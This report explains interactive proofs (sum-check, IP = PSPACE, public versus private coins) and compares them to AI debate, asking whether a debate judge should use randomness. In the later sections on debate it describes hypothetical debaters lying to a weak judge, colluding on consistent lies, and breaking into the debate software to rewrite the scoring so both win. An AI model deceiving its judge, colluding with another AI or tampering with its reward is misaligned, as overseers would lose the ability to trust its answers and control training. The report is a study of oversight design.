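# Does a debate judge gain power by tossing coins? Randomness in interactive proofs and in AI debate

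## Background: proof systems, complexity classes and AI debate

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak party, the verifier, questions a powerful party it does not trust, the prover, to find out whether a claim is true. Computer scientists have studied such conversations since the 1980s. In AI debate, proposed in 2018, two powerful AI systems argue against each other before a weak judge, usually a human, who picks the winner. The two set-ups look alike, but although the verifier's random choices matter enormously in interactive proofs, it is much less obvious whether a debate judge should make random choices too. Stating the question precisely requires a little complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve or check them.

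### Verifiers and provers

The reader of a proof in a book can only accept or reject it as written. An interactive proof is more like the questioning of a suspect in court, a comparison that opens the lecture on the subject in the University of Ottawa's complexity course *CSI 5138* (2023). The suspect's answers affect the jury's decision, and a good questioner chooses the next question based on the last answer.

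In the formal version, the verifier is a computer program limited to polynomial time, which means that on a question of length n it may take at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. The verifier always follows its own rules. The prover has no time limit, can compute anything, and may lie.

The notion goes back to 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed proofs that are only probably right. For a statement n bits long they allowed a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ that the recipient of the proof ends up believing something false, and they required the recipient to ask questions actively instead of just reading. Two quantities describe how good such a system is:

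- Completeness is the probability with which the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover plays honestly. It should be high, and textbooks usually ask for at least 2/3.
- Soundness error is the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Textbooks usually allow at most 1/3. With two debaters the definition needs one more condition, since a false claim may win simply because nobody competent opposed it: soundness error is then the largest probability with which the judge accepts a false claim although the honest debater plays well.

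The exact thresholds hardly matter, because repetition improves them. Suppose a verifier always accepts true claims and rejects false claims half the time. If it runs twenty times with fresh coins and accepts only when every run passes, the soundness error falls below one in a million.

### Five classes of problem

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that can be solved with a fixed kind of computational effort. Five such classes recur in this report.

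P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether there is a road route shorter than 300 kilometres from one town to another, which navigation software does routinely.

NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given a written proof. Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Finding such a group seems to require something close to trying every set of 300, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time program V such that for every true claim x, V(x, y) accepts for some short proof y, and for every false x, V(x, y) rejects for every y.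 This is a simple proof system in which the prover sends one message, the verifier tosses no coins, and the soundness error is zero.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given Go position if both sides play perfectly, where the board can be any size and the limit on the number of moves grows polynomially with it. A computer can solve this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next, so it never stores more than one game. A written proof seems hopeless because a winning strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten possible moves at each of thirty turns, the strategy must cover 10³⁰ lines of play.

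EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning a number of steps like 2ⁿ, or 2 raised to some power of n. One example is chess on boards of any size, without the rules that cut long games short. A game can then run for exponentially many moves, but a computer can still solve it by listing all the positions, of which there are exponentially many, and working backwards from the checkmates.

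NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. A "yes" answer to a NEXP problem can be checked in exponential time from a written proof, which may be exponentially long. One example is deciding whether a square floor can be covered with patterned tiles from a given catalogue so that neighbouring edges always match. If the width of the floor is given as a twenty-digit number, the question fits on a postcard, but a layout proving that the answer is "yes" lists at least 10³⁸ tiles.

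Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

P lies inside NP because a problem that one can solve quickly needs no proof, and EXP lies inside NEXP for the same reason. NP lies inside PSPACE because a computer can try all possible proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ different states. If it returns to a state, it will loop forever, so a machine that finishes must do so within exponential time.

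Nobody has proved that every inclusion in this chain is strict. Mathematicians know that NP is smaller than NEXP and that P is smaller than EXP, so at least one of the inclusions between P and EXP must be strict, but they don't know which. Complexity theorists believe that NP is smaller than PSPACE but have not proved it. Even the weaker statement that P is smaller than PSPACE remains open.

Whether NP and PSPACE differ is still open, but a related question was settled in November 2026, when AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reads the result as supplying no technique for separating the traditional classes. In a post from the same week, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%.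 A proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself separate NP from PSPACE, but the figure gives an idea of how firmly complexity theorists hold beliefs of this sort. The belief that NP and PSPACE differ matters here because, if they were the same class, much of the contrast between verifiers with and without coins would disappear.

### The debate game

People can train an AI system by rating its answers, but this stops working once the answers are too complicated for them to rate. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to train systems to criticise each other's answers and let a person judge the exchange.

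1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own probability of winning as large as possible.

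The paper's example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point that the judge can settle, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. A debater who abandons that line for a new one, for example by proposing Hawaii, has conceded it. Similarly, a beginner who cannot evaluate a single move in Go can still tell who won a game by checking that the players followed the rules and counting the score at the end.

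A debater is rewarded only for winning, so any incentive to be honest must come from the judge's decisions. The proposal therefore rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would behave this way at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would come close to such an equilibrium. After training, one can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2.

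"AI safety via debate" states clearly that its central claim is empirical, but its own evidence for the claim was modest. The judge, a small neural network, was trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit, one of them falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The true digit now won on 88.9% of the images. This is a large gain, but the rules favoured the honest debater, because debaters could choose which pixels to show and could not lie about them. The liar also had to commit to one false digit beforehand. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

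The hope can fail even if honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which gives an advantage to the first one that lies again. A human judge may also refuse to give up a false belief, whatever the honest debater says. Neither problem appears in the theoretical version of the game, where the debaters play perfectly and the judge is a polynomial-time program.

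### The analogy

The theoretical model of debate is older than AI debate. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys games in which one player of unlimited computational power argues that a statement is true, another argues that it is false, and a polynomial-time referee decides who is right. In the theorems discussed below, the debaters likewise want opposite verdicts and cannot switch sides.

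Put such a judge next to the verifier of an interactive proof, and an argument suggests itself.

1. Random questions lift a verifier who faces a single prover from NP to PSPACE. Without coins it can check exactly the problems in NP, and with coins exactly those in PSPACE.
2. A debate judge resembles that verifier.
3. So a debate judge should toss coins too.

Premise 1 combines two theorems, and only the word "lift" depends on the unproved belief that NP is the smaller class. Premise 2 rests on a resemblance between the judge and the verifier. Both are limited to polynomial time, and both deal with far more capable parties whose claims they cannot trust. But the judge hears from two powerful parties with opposed interests, while the verifier hears from one. The resemblance is weaker still when the judge is a person, since theorists usually model human judgement as a black box instead of a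 program whose steps one can inspect.

The premises do not imply the conclusion unless the coins do something for the verifier that the judge also needs and cannot get another way. This is open to doubt, because Irving and colleagues showed that debate reaches all of PSPACE with a judge who tosses no coins. But that result assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power, and a judge might want coins for other reasons, such as to read less or to cope with debaters who cannot compute everything.

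### Four things that "randomised judge" can mean

It also depends on what one takes a randomised judge to be. The phrase covers at least four arrangements.

The judge may toss coins during the debate to choose at random what a debater has to answer next, as the verifier in premise 1 does. It matters whether the debaters see these random bits. Coins are visible if the debaters see them as soon as the judge tosses them, and hidden if the debaters do not see them. The literature calls these public and private coins.

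The judge may instead make random spot checks. The debaters finish their argument first, and coin tosses then decide which parts of the transcript the judge reads. Feigenbaum measures such judges by how many coins they toss and how many bits of the transcript they read. The debaters cannot adapt to the tosses, though they know throughout the debate that the judge might read any passage.

The judge may also be chosen at random. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to counter people's tendency to favour arguments for what they already believe. Even if each judge were entirely predictable, the debaters would not know which judges they had to persuade. The vote helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err 30% of the time, independently of one another, the majority errs about 22% of the time, but the vote does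 not correct a prejudice that all three share.

Finally, the verdict may be noisy. The same judge, given the same transcript on another day, might decide the other way. Human judges are naturally inconsistent like this, and the noise turns a win or a loss into a probability of winning. Irving and colleagues saw a possible use for it in debates where the order of speaking matters. In Go, the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. A similar correction in debate would need a probability to adjust rather than a bare win or loss, and the noise would have to be large enough compared with the advantage being cancelled.

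## Why a single prover must not foresee the questions

A verifier that tosses no coins is a fixed program that the prover knows, so a conversation with it achieves nothing that a written proof could not.

### A predictable verifier can check only NP

The verifier's first question depends only on the claim, so the prover can compute it before the conversation starts. The second question depends on the claim and on the prover's first answer, which the prover chooses itself, so the prover can compute that one too, and so on up to the verdict. The prover can therefore write out both sides of the conversation and hand it over as a single document. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook draft, use this to prove that deterministic verifiers reach exactly NP:

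1. The written proof is the list of questions and answers. It is short, because a polynomial-time verifier has no time for a long conversation.
2. To check it, a reader runs the verifier's program, confirms that the program really would ask each listed question at that point, and confirms that it accepts at the end.
3. If the claim is true, the conversation with the honest prover passes this check.
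4. If the claim is false, no document passes. If one did, a liar could read its answers off the document and the verifier would accept. A verifier without coins accepts either always or never, so any soundness error below 1 means that no such liar exists.

The other direction is immediate, since an NP proof is already a one-message conversation with such a verifier.

A winning strategy for Go is too long to write down only because the opponent's moves are unknown. If every one of the opponent's moves is known beforehand, the record of one won game is a winning strategy, and it fits on a page. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) concludes more generally that there is no point in interacting with a party whose moves one can easily predict.

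### Coins do not help a verifier that may never err

Suppose the verifier tosses coins but must never accept a false claim, however the coins fall. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) proved in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that this verifier again has only the power of NP. The written proof now lists a sequence of coin tosses as well as the conversation, and the reader runs the verifier's program with those tosses. For a true claim, many sequences lead to acceptance, so the prover can write one down. For a false claim, no combination of tosses and answers makes the verifier accept, so the prover gains nothing by choosing the tosses.

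So a verifier that goes beyond NP must run some risk of accepting a false claim, although repetition can make that risk tiny. It can avoid the opposite mistake, rejecting a true claim. Furer and colleagues start from a proof system with a very small error and have the prover begin by sending k strings of bits. The prover and verifier then run k copies of the original conversation in parallel. The verifier tosses one set of coins, combines it with each string to get the coins for that copy, and accepts if any copy ends in acceptance. If the claim is true, only a tiny fraction of coin sequences lead to rejection in the original system, and the prover can choose its strings so that at least one copy gets coins that lead to acceptance, whatever the verifier tosses. If the claim is false, running k copies multiplies the prover's chance of success by at most k, so that chance stays below 1/3 if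 the original error was below 1/(3k).

Furer and colleagues point out that this asymmetry matters in practice. The theory assumes ideal coins, but a real verifier might use pseudorandom bits from a program, and then the guarantees about probabilities may fail. A verifier can be designed so that its acceptance of true claims doesn't depend on the quality of its coins, but beyond NP its protection against false claims always does.

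### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than NP, even with a small risk of error allowed. They did not expect a prover to be able to show that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, meaning a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. One such assignment proves that a formula can be satisfied, but nothing comparable seems to prove that it cannot.

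Lund and colleagues found a method, known as the sum-check protocol, that does this and more. Its usual form today, which Babai and Fortnow, and Shamir, developed from the original, lets a prover convince a verifier of exactly how many satisfying assignments a formula has.

A natural first attempt shows why the method needs algebra. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and the prover claims a certain count. The verifier asks for two smaller counts, one with the first variable false and one with it true, and checks that they add up to the claimed count. It then tosses a coin to pick one of the two and repeats the process with the next variable, until one variable is left and it can check the count itself. If the original count is wrong, at least one of the smaller counts must be wrong too, but a lying prover can keep the other correct. The verifier then catches the lie only if all 99 tosses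 pick the incorrect count, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁹.

The remedy is to turn the formula into a polynomial, because an error in a polynomial cannot stay in one corner. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not x" by 1 − x, "x and y" by xy, and "x or y" by x + y − xy. At zeros and ones the polynomial gives the same verdicts as the formula. But it also has a value at 2 or at 57, where the formula means nothing, and the verifier will put its random questions there. (For this the verifier needs to see how the formula is built, so the method fails when a black box such as human judgement takes the formula's place.)

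All calculations use only the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 101, for example, 105 counts as 4, and the only numbers are 0 to 100. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree on at most d of these numbers. If d is much smaller than the prime, a wrong polynomial therefore differs from the correct one at almost every number.

Take the formula "x₁ or x₂", which becomes

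g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

Its values at the four possible assignments are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the true sum is 3. With an honest prover the protocol runs like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover adds up g over both values of x₂, leaves x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the result. This is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 1.
3. The verifier checks that the message has degree at most 1 and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. Here 1 + 2 = 3.
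4. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 100, the challenge, and announces it.
5. The verifier puts the challenge in place of x₁, adds up g over x₂ itself, and compares the result with the value of the prover's message. If the challenge is 7, then g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8, and X + 1 is also 8.

A liar who claims that the sum is 4 cannot send X + 1, because it would fail in step 3. The liar needs a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3. But 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree only at X = 0. If the challenge is 7, the liar's message gives 15 where the verifier computes 8, so the verifier catches the lie. The liar goes undetected only if the challenge is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance.

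If the liar knows beforehand that the challenge will be 5, it can look for a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and whose value at 5 is the correct one, 6. The liar can then send 57X + 24. Its values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105 and so count as 4, and its value at 5 is 309, which counts as 6. The verifier finds nothing wrong and accepts a false claim.

The same trick works for every foreseen challenge except 51, which acts as one half in this arithmetic because 2 × 51 = 102 counts as 1. A straight line's value halfway between 0 and 1 is half the sum of its values at those two points, so a false total exposes the liar there. Only straight lines have this exception, because messages of degree 2 or more give the liar enough freedom to prepare for any challenge it foresees.

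With more variables, steps 2 to 4 repeat. After the verifier announces a challenge a, the new claim is that the sum of g(a, x₂, …, xₙ) over the remaining n − 1 variables equals s(a), where s is the polynomial the prover sent. If the old claim was false, the new one is also false unless a is one of the at most d numbers where s agrees with the correct polynomial. When only one variable is left, the verifier computes the sum itself.

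A liar thus gets one small chance per round, and its total chance is at most nd/p, where n is the number of variables, d the polynomial's degree and p the prime. Arora and Barak use a prime larger than 2ⁿ. A formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions on three variables each gives a polynomial of degree at most 1,200, so the soundness error is below 1 in 10²⁵. The verifier handles only numbers of at most 200 bits and polynomials with at most 1,201 coefficients, but the honest prover has to add up the polynomial's values at 2⁹⁹ assignments for its first message.

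### From counting to all of PSPACE

Boston University's *Lecture Notes 22* date the result of Lund and colleagues to 13 December 1989 and Shamir's extension of their method to 26 December. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, applied the method to formulas with quantifiers, such as "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that …". These formulas have the structure of a game, in which I have a move such that, for every reply of yours, I have another move, and so on. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into the question of whether such a formula is true.

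In the polynomial version, "there is" becomes a sum over the values 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes a product. The formula is true if and only if the result is not zero. In a round for a product, the verifier checks that multiplying the message's values at 0 and 1, instead of adding them, gives the claimed value.

Unlike a sum, each product can double the polynomial's degree. Goldreich gives an example in which n nested products turn x + y into (x(x + 1)) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. With 30 products the degree is above a billion, and the polynomial has too many coefficients for the prover to send. The degree can be reduced because the truth of the formula depends only on the values at 0 and 1, where every higher power of x equals x. For instance, x³ + x² can be replaced with 2x, since both are 0 at 0 and 2 at 1.

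Shamir kept the degree down by adding dummy variables. Shen's later version instead adds steps between the quantifiers that replace a polynomial q(X) with X·q(1) + (1 − X)·q(0). The verifier cannot trust the prover to make this replacement correctly, so each step has its own message and random challenge. There are on the order of n² of these steps, and their messages have degree at most 2.

The total can also be as large as about 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, so the prover chooses a prime of manageable size that leaves a non-zero remainder when the total is divided by it. A lying prover gains nothing from this choice, because the total for a false formula is zero, which leaves remainder zero with every prime.

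This shows that interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE. They reach no further, and the reason is easiest to see in the tree of all possible conversations used in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997). Where the prover speaks, the value of a position is the largest value among its continuations, since the prover picks the best. Where the verifier speaks, it is the average, since coin tosses choose the continuation. The value at the root is the best possible prover's chance of getting the verifier to accept. A computer can calculate it branch by branch, reusing its memory as it would for Go, and then check whether it is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

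The other direction was hard because an interactive proof needs a wide gap between the chances of winning with a true claim and with a false one. Feigenbaum describes "games against nature", in which a strategic player faces an opponent who moves at random, and a claim is true if the player can win with probability at least 1/2. These games also capture exactly PSPACE, but the chance of winning with a false claim may be so close below 1/2 that no feasible number of repetitions would distinguish it from a true one. Sum-check creates the gap by making almost every random challenge useful for catching a false claim.

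### Visible coins are enough

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier announces each random challenge as soon as it has drawn it. The order of events protects the verifier, because the prover has to commit to a polynomial before the verifier draws each challenge.

Other proofs seem to need the coin tosses to stay secret. Arora and Barak introduce them with a taste test. Marla claims that Coke and Pepsi taste different. Out of her sight, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes on the left, pours them into unmarked cups, and then asks her which is which. If the drinks tasted the same, her chance of being right fifty times in a row would be less than 1 in 10¹⁵. The test is worthless if Marla can see the coin.

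The mathematical counterpart concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, one writes down the relabelling. To prove that they are not, one would have to rule out every relabelling, and when Goldreich surveyed the subject in 2008 nobody knew a short written proof for this. There is, however, a short conversation:

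1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels at random, and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph from which the shuffled copy came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of the first looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. If the prover could see the coin tosses, it would know which graph was copied and could answer correctly even when the graphs are isomorphic.

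Yet Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that a single prover never needs to be kept in the dark. Their idea is to replace the guessing test by a question about the size of a set. Consider all labelled graphs that are isomorphic to the first graph or to the second. Two graphs with six points and no symmetries have 6! = 720 labelled versions each. If the two are isomorphic, the versions coincide and the set has 720 members. If not, it has 1,440. (For graphs with symmetries one counts slightly different objects, so that the factor of two survives.) The prover now has to show that the set is the larger one:

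1. The verifier picks a random hash function, which scatters graphs over the 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and a random target string. It announces both.
2. The prover looks for a member of the set that lands on the target, and sends it with the relabelling that proves its membership.
3. The verifier checks the relabelling and the hash.

A larger set is more likely to hit a random target. By the bounds in Arora and Barak, the prover succeeds at least 26% of the time if the set has 1,440 members and at most 18% of the time if it has 720. The verifier can tell the two rates apart with a few hundred repetitions. Although the prover sees every coin, a lying prover cannot enlarge the set, because it was fixed before the verifier tossed any of them.

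The general theorem applies the same trick to any conversation. The prover shows that it would have convinced the original verifier, which kept its coins hidden, on a large set of coin sequences. This adds at most two messages. As Goldreich puts it, random questions are as powerful as clever ones. The verifier can send only coin tosses and do all its computation at the end.

Hiding the coins is still useful. In the graph test with hidden coins, the prover sends a single bit. If a fixed number of bits from the prover also sufficed with visible coins, a bound proved by Goldreich and Håstad implies that a fast randomised algorithm could decide graph isomorphism without any prover. The Goldwasser–Sipser method of making the coins visible also slows the honest prover down by more than any polynomial factor, as Arnon and Rothblum (2021) note in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive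 Proofs*. This matters for a prover that has to run on a real computer, though not for one with unlimited power. The Goldwasser–Sipser theorem is about one prover, so it leaves open what hidden coins do when two debaters oppose each other.

### Short conversations probably need no coins at all

The class AM, named for Arthur (the verifier) and Merlin (the prover), contains the problems that a verifier can check in one exchange with visible coins. The verifier sends random bits, the prover answers, and the verifier decides without further tosses. Any interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, including the one for graph non-isomorphism, can be compressed into this form.

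Under standard hardness assumptions, AM equals NP, so these proofs can do without coins. Roughly, the assumptions are that some problems solvable in exponential time stay hard even for very large special-purpose circuits with access to an NP oracle. Such a problem can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that can replace truly random bits. The seed is so short that only polynomially many seeds exist, so the prover can write down an answer for every one. The verifier checks them all and accepts if most are convincing. The prover foresees every question, but this does no harm because it has to answer all of them. If the assumptions hold, any two non-isomorphic graphs have a short written proof that they are not isomorphic.

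The same approach fails for long conversations. If each round has 1,000 possible seeds, two rounds give a million possible conversations, which one could still write down in principle, but 100 rounds give 10³⁰⁰. Using one short seed for the whole conversation would keep the number small, but it creates a worse problem because an all-powerful prover could work out the seed after a few challenges and then predict all the remaining ones.

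It also seems impossible to shorten the long conversations by much first. Katz (2005), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, explains that constant-round proofs of unsatisfiability would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes between NP and PSPACE, each allowing one more alternation between "there is" and "for every", and most theorists believe that the series never ends. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, describes a version of sum-check that packs about log n variables into each round, so a formula with n variables needs only about n/log n rounds. Reducing the number much further would give unsatisfiability one-exchange proofs that take far less than exponential time, which contradicts common beliefs.

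Proofs with many rounds therefore seem to need coins. If someone could remove the coins from these proofs too, every problem in PSPACE would have short written proofs, and NP would equal PSPACE.

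## How a second debater does the work of the coin

Suppose someone claims that an electronic circuit is as small as possible, meaning that no circuit with fewer gates computes the same function. A written proof would apparently have to rule out every smaller circuit. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, settle such claims with two debaters and two messages. Bob, who disputes the claim, presents a smaller circuit that he says computes the same function. Alice, who defends it, replies with an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. The judge, who tosses no coins, counts the gates and runs both circuits on that input. If the claim is true, Alice always has a reply, because every smaller circuit differs from the original on some input. If it is false, Bob can present a smaller circuit that matches the original on every input, so Alice has no reply.

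In what follows, Alice always argues that the claim is true and Bob that it is false.

### Quantifiers as moves

The claim about the circuit has the form "for every smaller circuit there is an input such that …". Bob chooses whatever follows "for every", and Alice chooses whatever follows "there is". Any formula with quantifiers can be turned into a debate like this. The debaters choose values for the variables in order, and then the judge evaluates the formula. Alice wins if it is true.

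The order of the moves matters. Let x and y each be 0 or 1. "For every y there is an x different from y" is true, and Alice wins because she sees y before she picks x. "There is an x such that every y is different from x" is false, and Bob wins by copying Alice's choice.

Irving and colleagues point out that each extra message takes the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy. With no messages the judge can decide the problems in P, and with one message from Alice those in NP. If Bob may reply, the judge can decide claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y …". If the number of messages may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer (their Theorem 1). The proof is two lines long because it starts from the same quantified formulas as Shamir's, and two debaters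 can argue about these directly, without polynomials or random challenges.

Long before AI debate, *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) proved the theorem for an imaginary computer that can split into copies of itself. At some steps the computer accepts if at least one copy accepts, and at others only if all do. This becomes a debate if Alice picks which copy to follow at steps of the first kind and Bob picks at steps of the second.

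### Why debate reaches exactly PSPACE

We can use the tree of all possible conversations again to show that debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, this time with Bob in place of the verifier's coins. Bob picks the continuation that is worst for Alice, so we take the minimum value over his choices instead of the average over coin tosses. With a deterministic judge, every finished debate is worth 1 or 0 to Alice, so every earlier position is too. A computer can work out the value at the root one branch at a time, and Chandra and colleagues show that the memory it needs is at most proportional to the time the debate and the verdict take.

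The other direction also has a direct proof, which shows Bob's contribution more clearly than the formulas do. Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory, so its state at any moment is a string of 100 bits. Alice claims that it gets from its starting state to a particular accepting state within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many for a judge to follow.

1. Alice names the state that the computer is in halfway through.
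2. Bob says which half of the run he disputes, the one before that state or the one after it.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half. After 100 rounds only a single step is left.
4. The judge checks whether the computer's rules lead from the first state to the second in one step. (Alice also wins if the two states are identical, which covers runs that finish early.)

If the claim is true, Alice names the real halfway states, so whichever half Bob disputes is also true. If the claim is false, no halfway state can make both halves true, so Bob can always dispute a false half, and the judge ends up with a false step to check. Alice sends 100 states of 100 bits each, and Bob sends 100 single bits. In general, the debate's length grows with the square of the memory.

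This judge never accepts a false claim if Bob plays well. A verifier that faces one prover and never accepts a false claim cannot go beyond NP, because a record of the conversation would serve as a written proof. A record of a debate that Alice won does not prove her claim, since Bob may have played badly or Alice may have made up his lines.

The halving method requires each step of the computation to have only one correct outcome. Irving and colleagues consider a simulation with chance events at every step. Alice could choose these events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable, and Bob could not point to any one step as false. In theory this is easy to fix by setting all the random numbers as part of the question before the debate begins, so the judge still tosses no coins. But Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play this version,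 especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the primes below 2ⁿ. One can test a single number quickly, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and the best counting method they knew of in 2018 took roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps. In the debate, Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. The judge subtracts to get Alice's count for the upper half. Bob says which half has a false count, and they repeat the process on that half until one number is left.

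Below 16 there are six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven.

| Range | Alice's total | Her lower half | Her upper half | True counts of the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

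Alice could have split her false total differently, for example into 5 and 2, but then Bob would have disputed the lower half. The errors in the two halves must add up to the error in the total, so at least one half must be wrong. If Alice had told the truth and split six correctly at every stage, Bob would have ended up at a number she was right about, whichever halves he disputed. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 subtractions and one primality test.

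### Unpredictable challenges and worst-case challenges

If a coin replaces Bob, it picks the lower or upper half at random. Alice can keep one half correct at every stage, as she does in the table, so the coin picks the half with the false claim with probability 1/2 each time. It has to do so four times in a row to catch her, which gives a chance of 1 in 16. This is no better than picking one of the 16 numbers at random and checking Alice's claim about it. To catch her with probability 2/3, the judge would have to repeat the procedure 18 times, which is more work than testing all 16 numbers. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a single run with the coin would catch her with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, while Bob would catch her every time.

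The sum-check protocol overcomes this difficulty by using polynomials to spread the lie so widely that a random challenge is likely to catch it. The debate doesn't need to spread the lie, because Bob knows where to look for it.

The verifier's coins protect the judge because Alice cannot know the challenge when she commits herself. Bob's challenges don't need to be unpredictable, because he chooses the worst one for her after she has done so. In the prime debate, Alice may know that if she splits seven into 4 and 3 he will dispute the upper half, and that if she splits it into 5 and 2 he will dispute the lower. But she cannot prepare a lie that survives his challenge, since it depends on the split she has just made.

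Barrington and Maciel call it surprising that a prover can convince a coin-tossing Bob of exactly the same things as a clever Bob, namely everything in PSPACE. But the coin-tossing Bob can't replace the clever one in the plain halving game, and needs a game built from polynomials instead.

### What the opponent must be like

In the prime debate, one mistake by Bob is enough for the protection to fail. If in the first round he disputes the lower half, where Alice's count of 4 is correct, she can make only true claims from then on. The judge will then accept her false claim that there are seven primes below 16.

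Bob must therefore want to win, which is why the game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, but rejected the idea because the two could collude on lies that fit together. They also describe more drastic collusion, in which a debater breaks into the software that runs the debate and changes the scoring so that both sides win forever. Bob could win by reporting the attempt, but he would have a reason to do so only if he still preferred winning alone to a shared win.

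Bob must also be able to find the flaw. To choose correctly in the first round, he has to know how many primes there are between 8 and 15, which is the same kind of problem Alice had to solve. If he wants to win but cannot count primes, he can only guess, which makes him exactly as useful as the coin. Using the same AI system for both debaters keeps them about equally strong, but a flaw may be too hard for either of them to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem with a different debate format. With language models, one can at least measure the opponent's ability beforehand. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on consultancy, where one AI argues without an opponent, when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In an earlier version of the paper, they advise checking that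 the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

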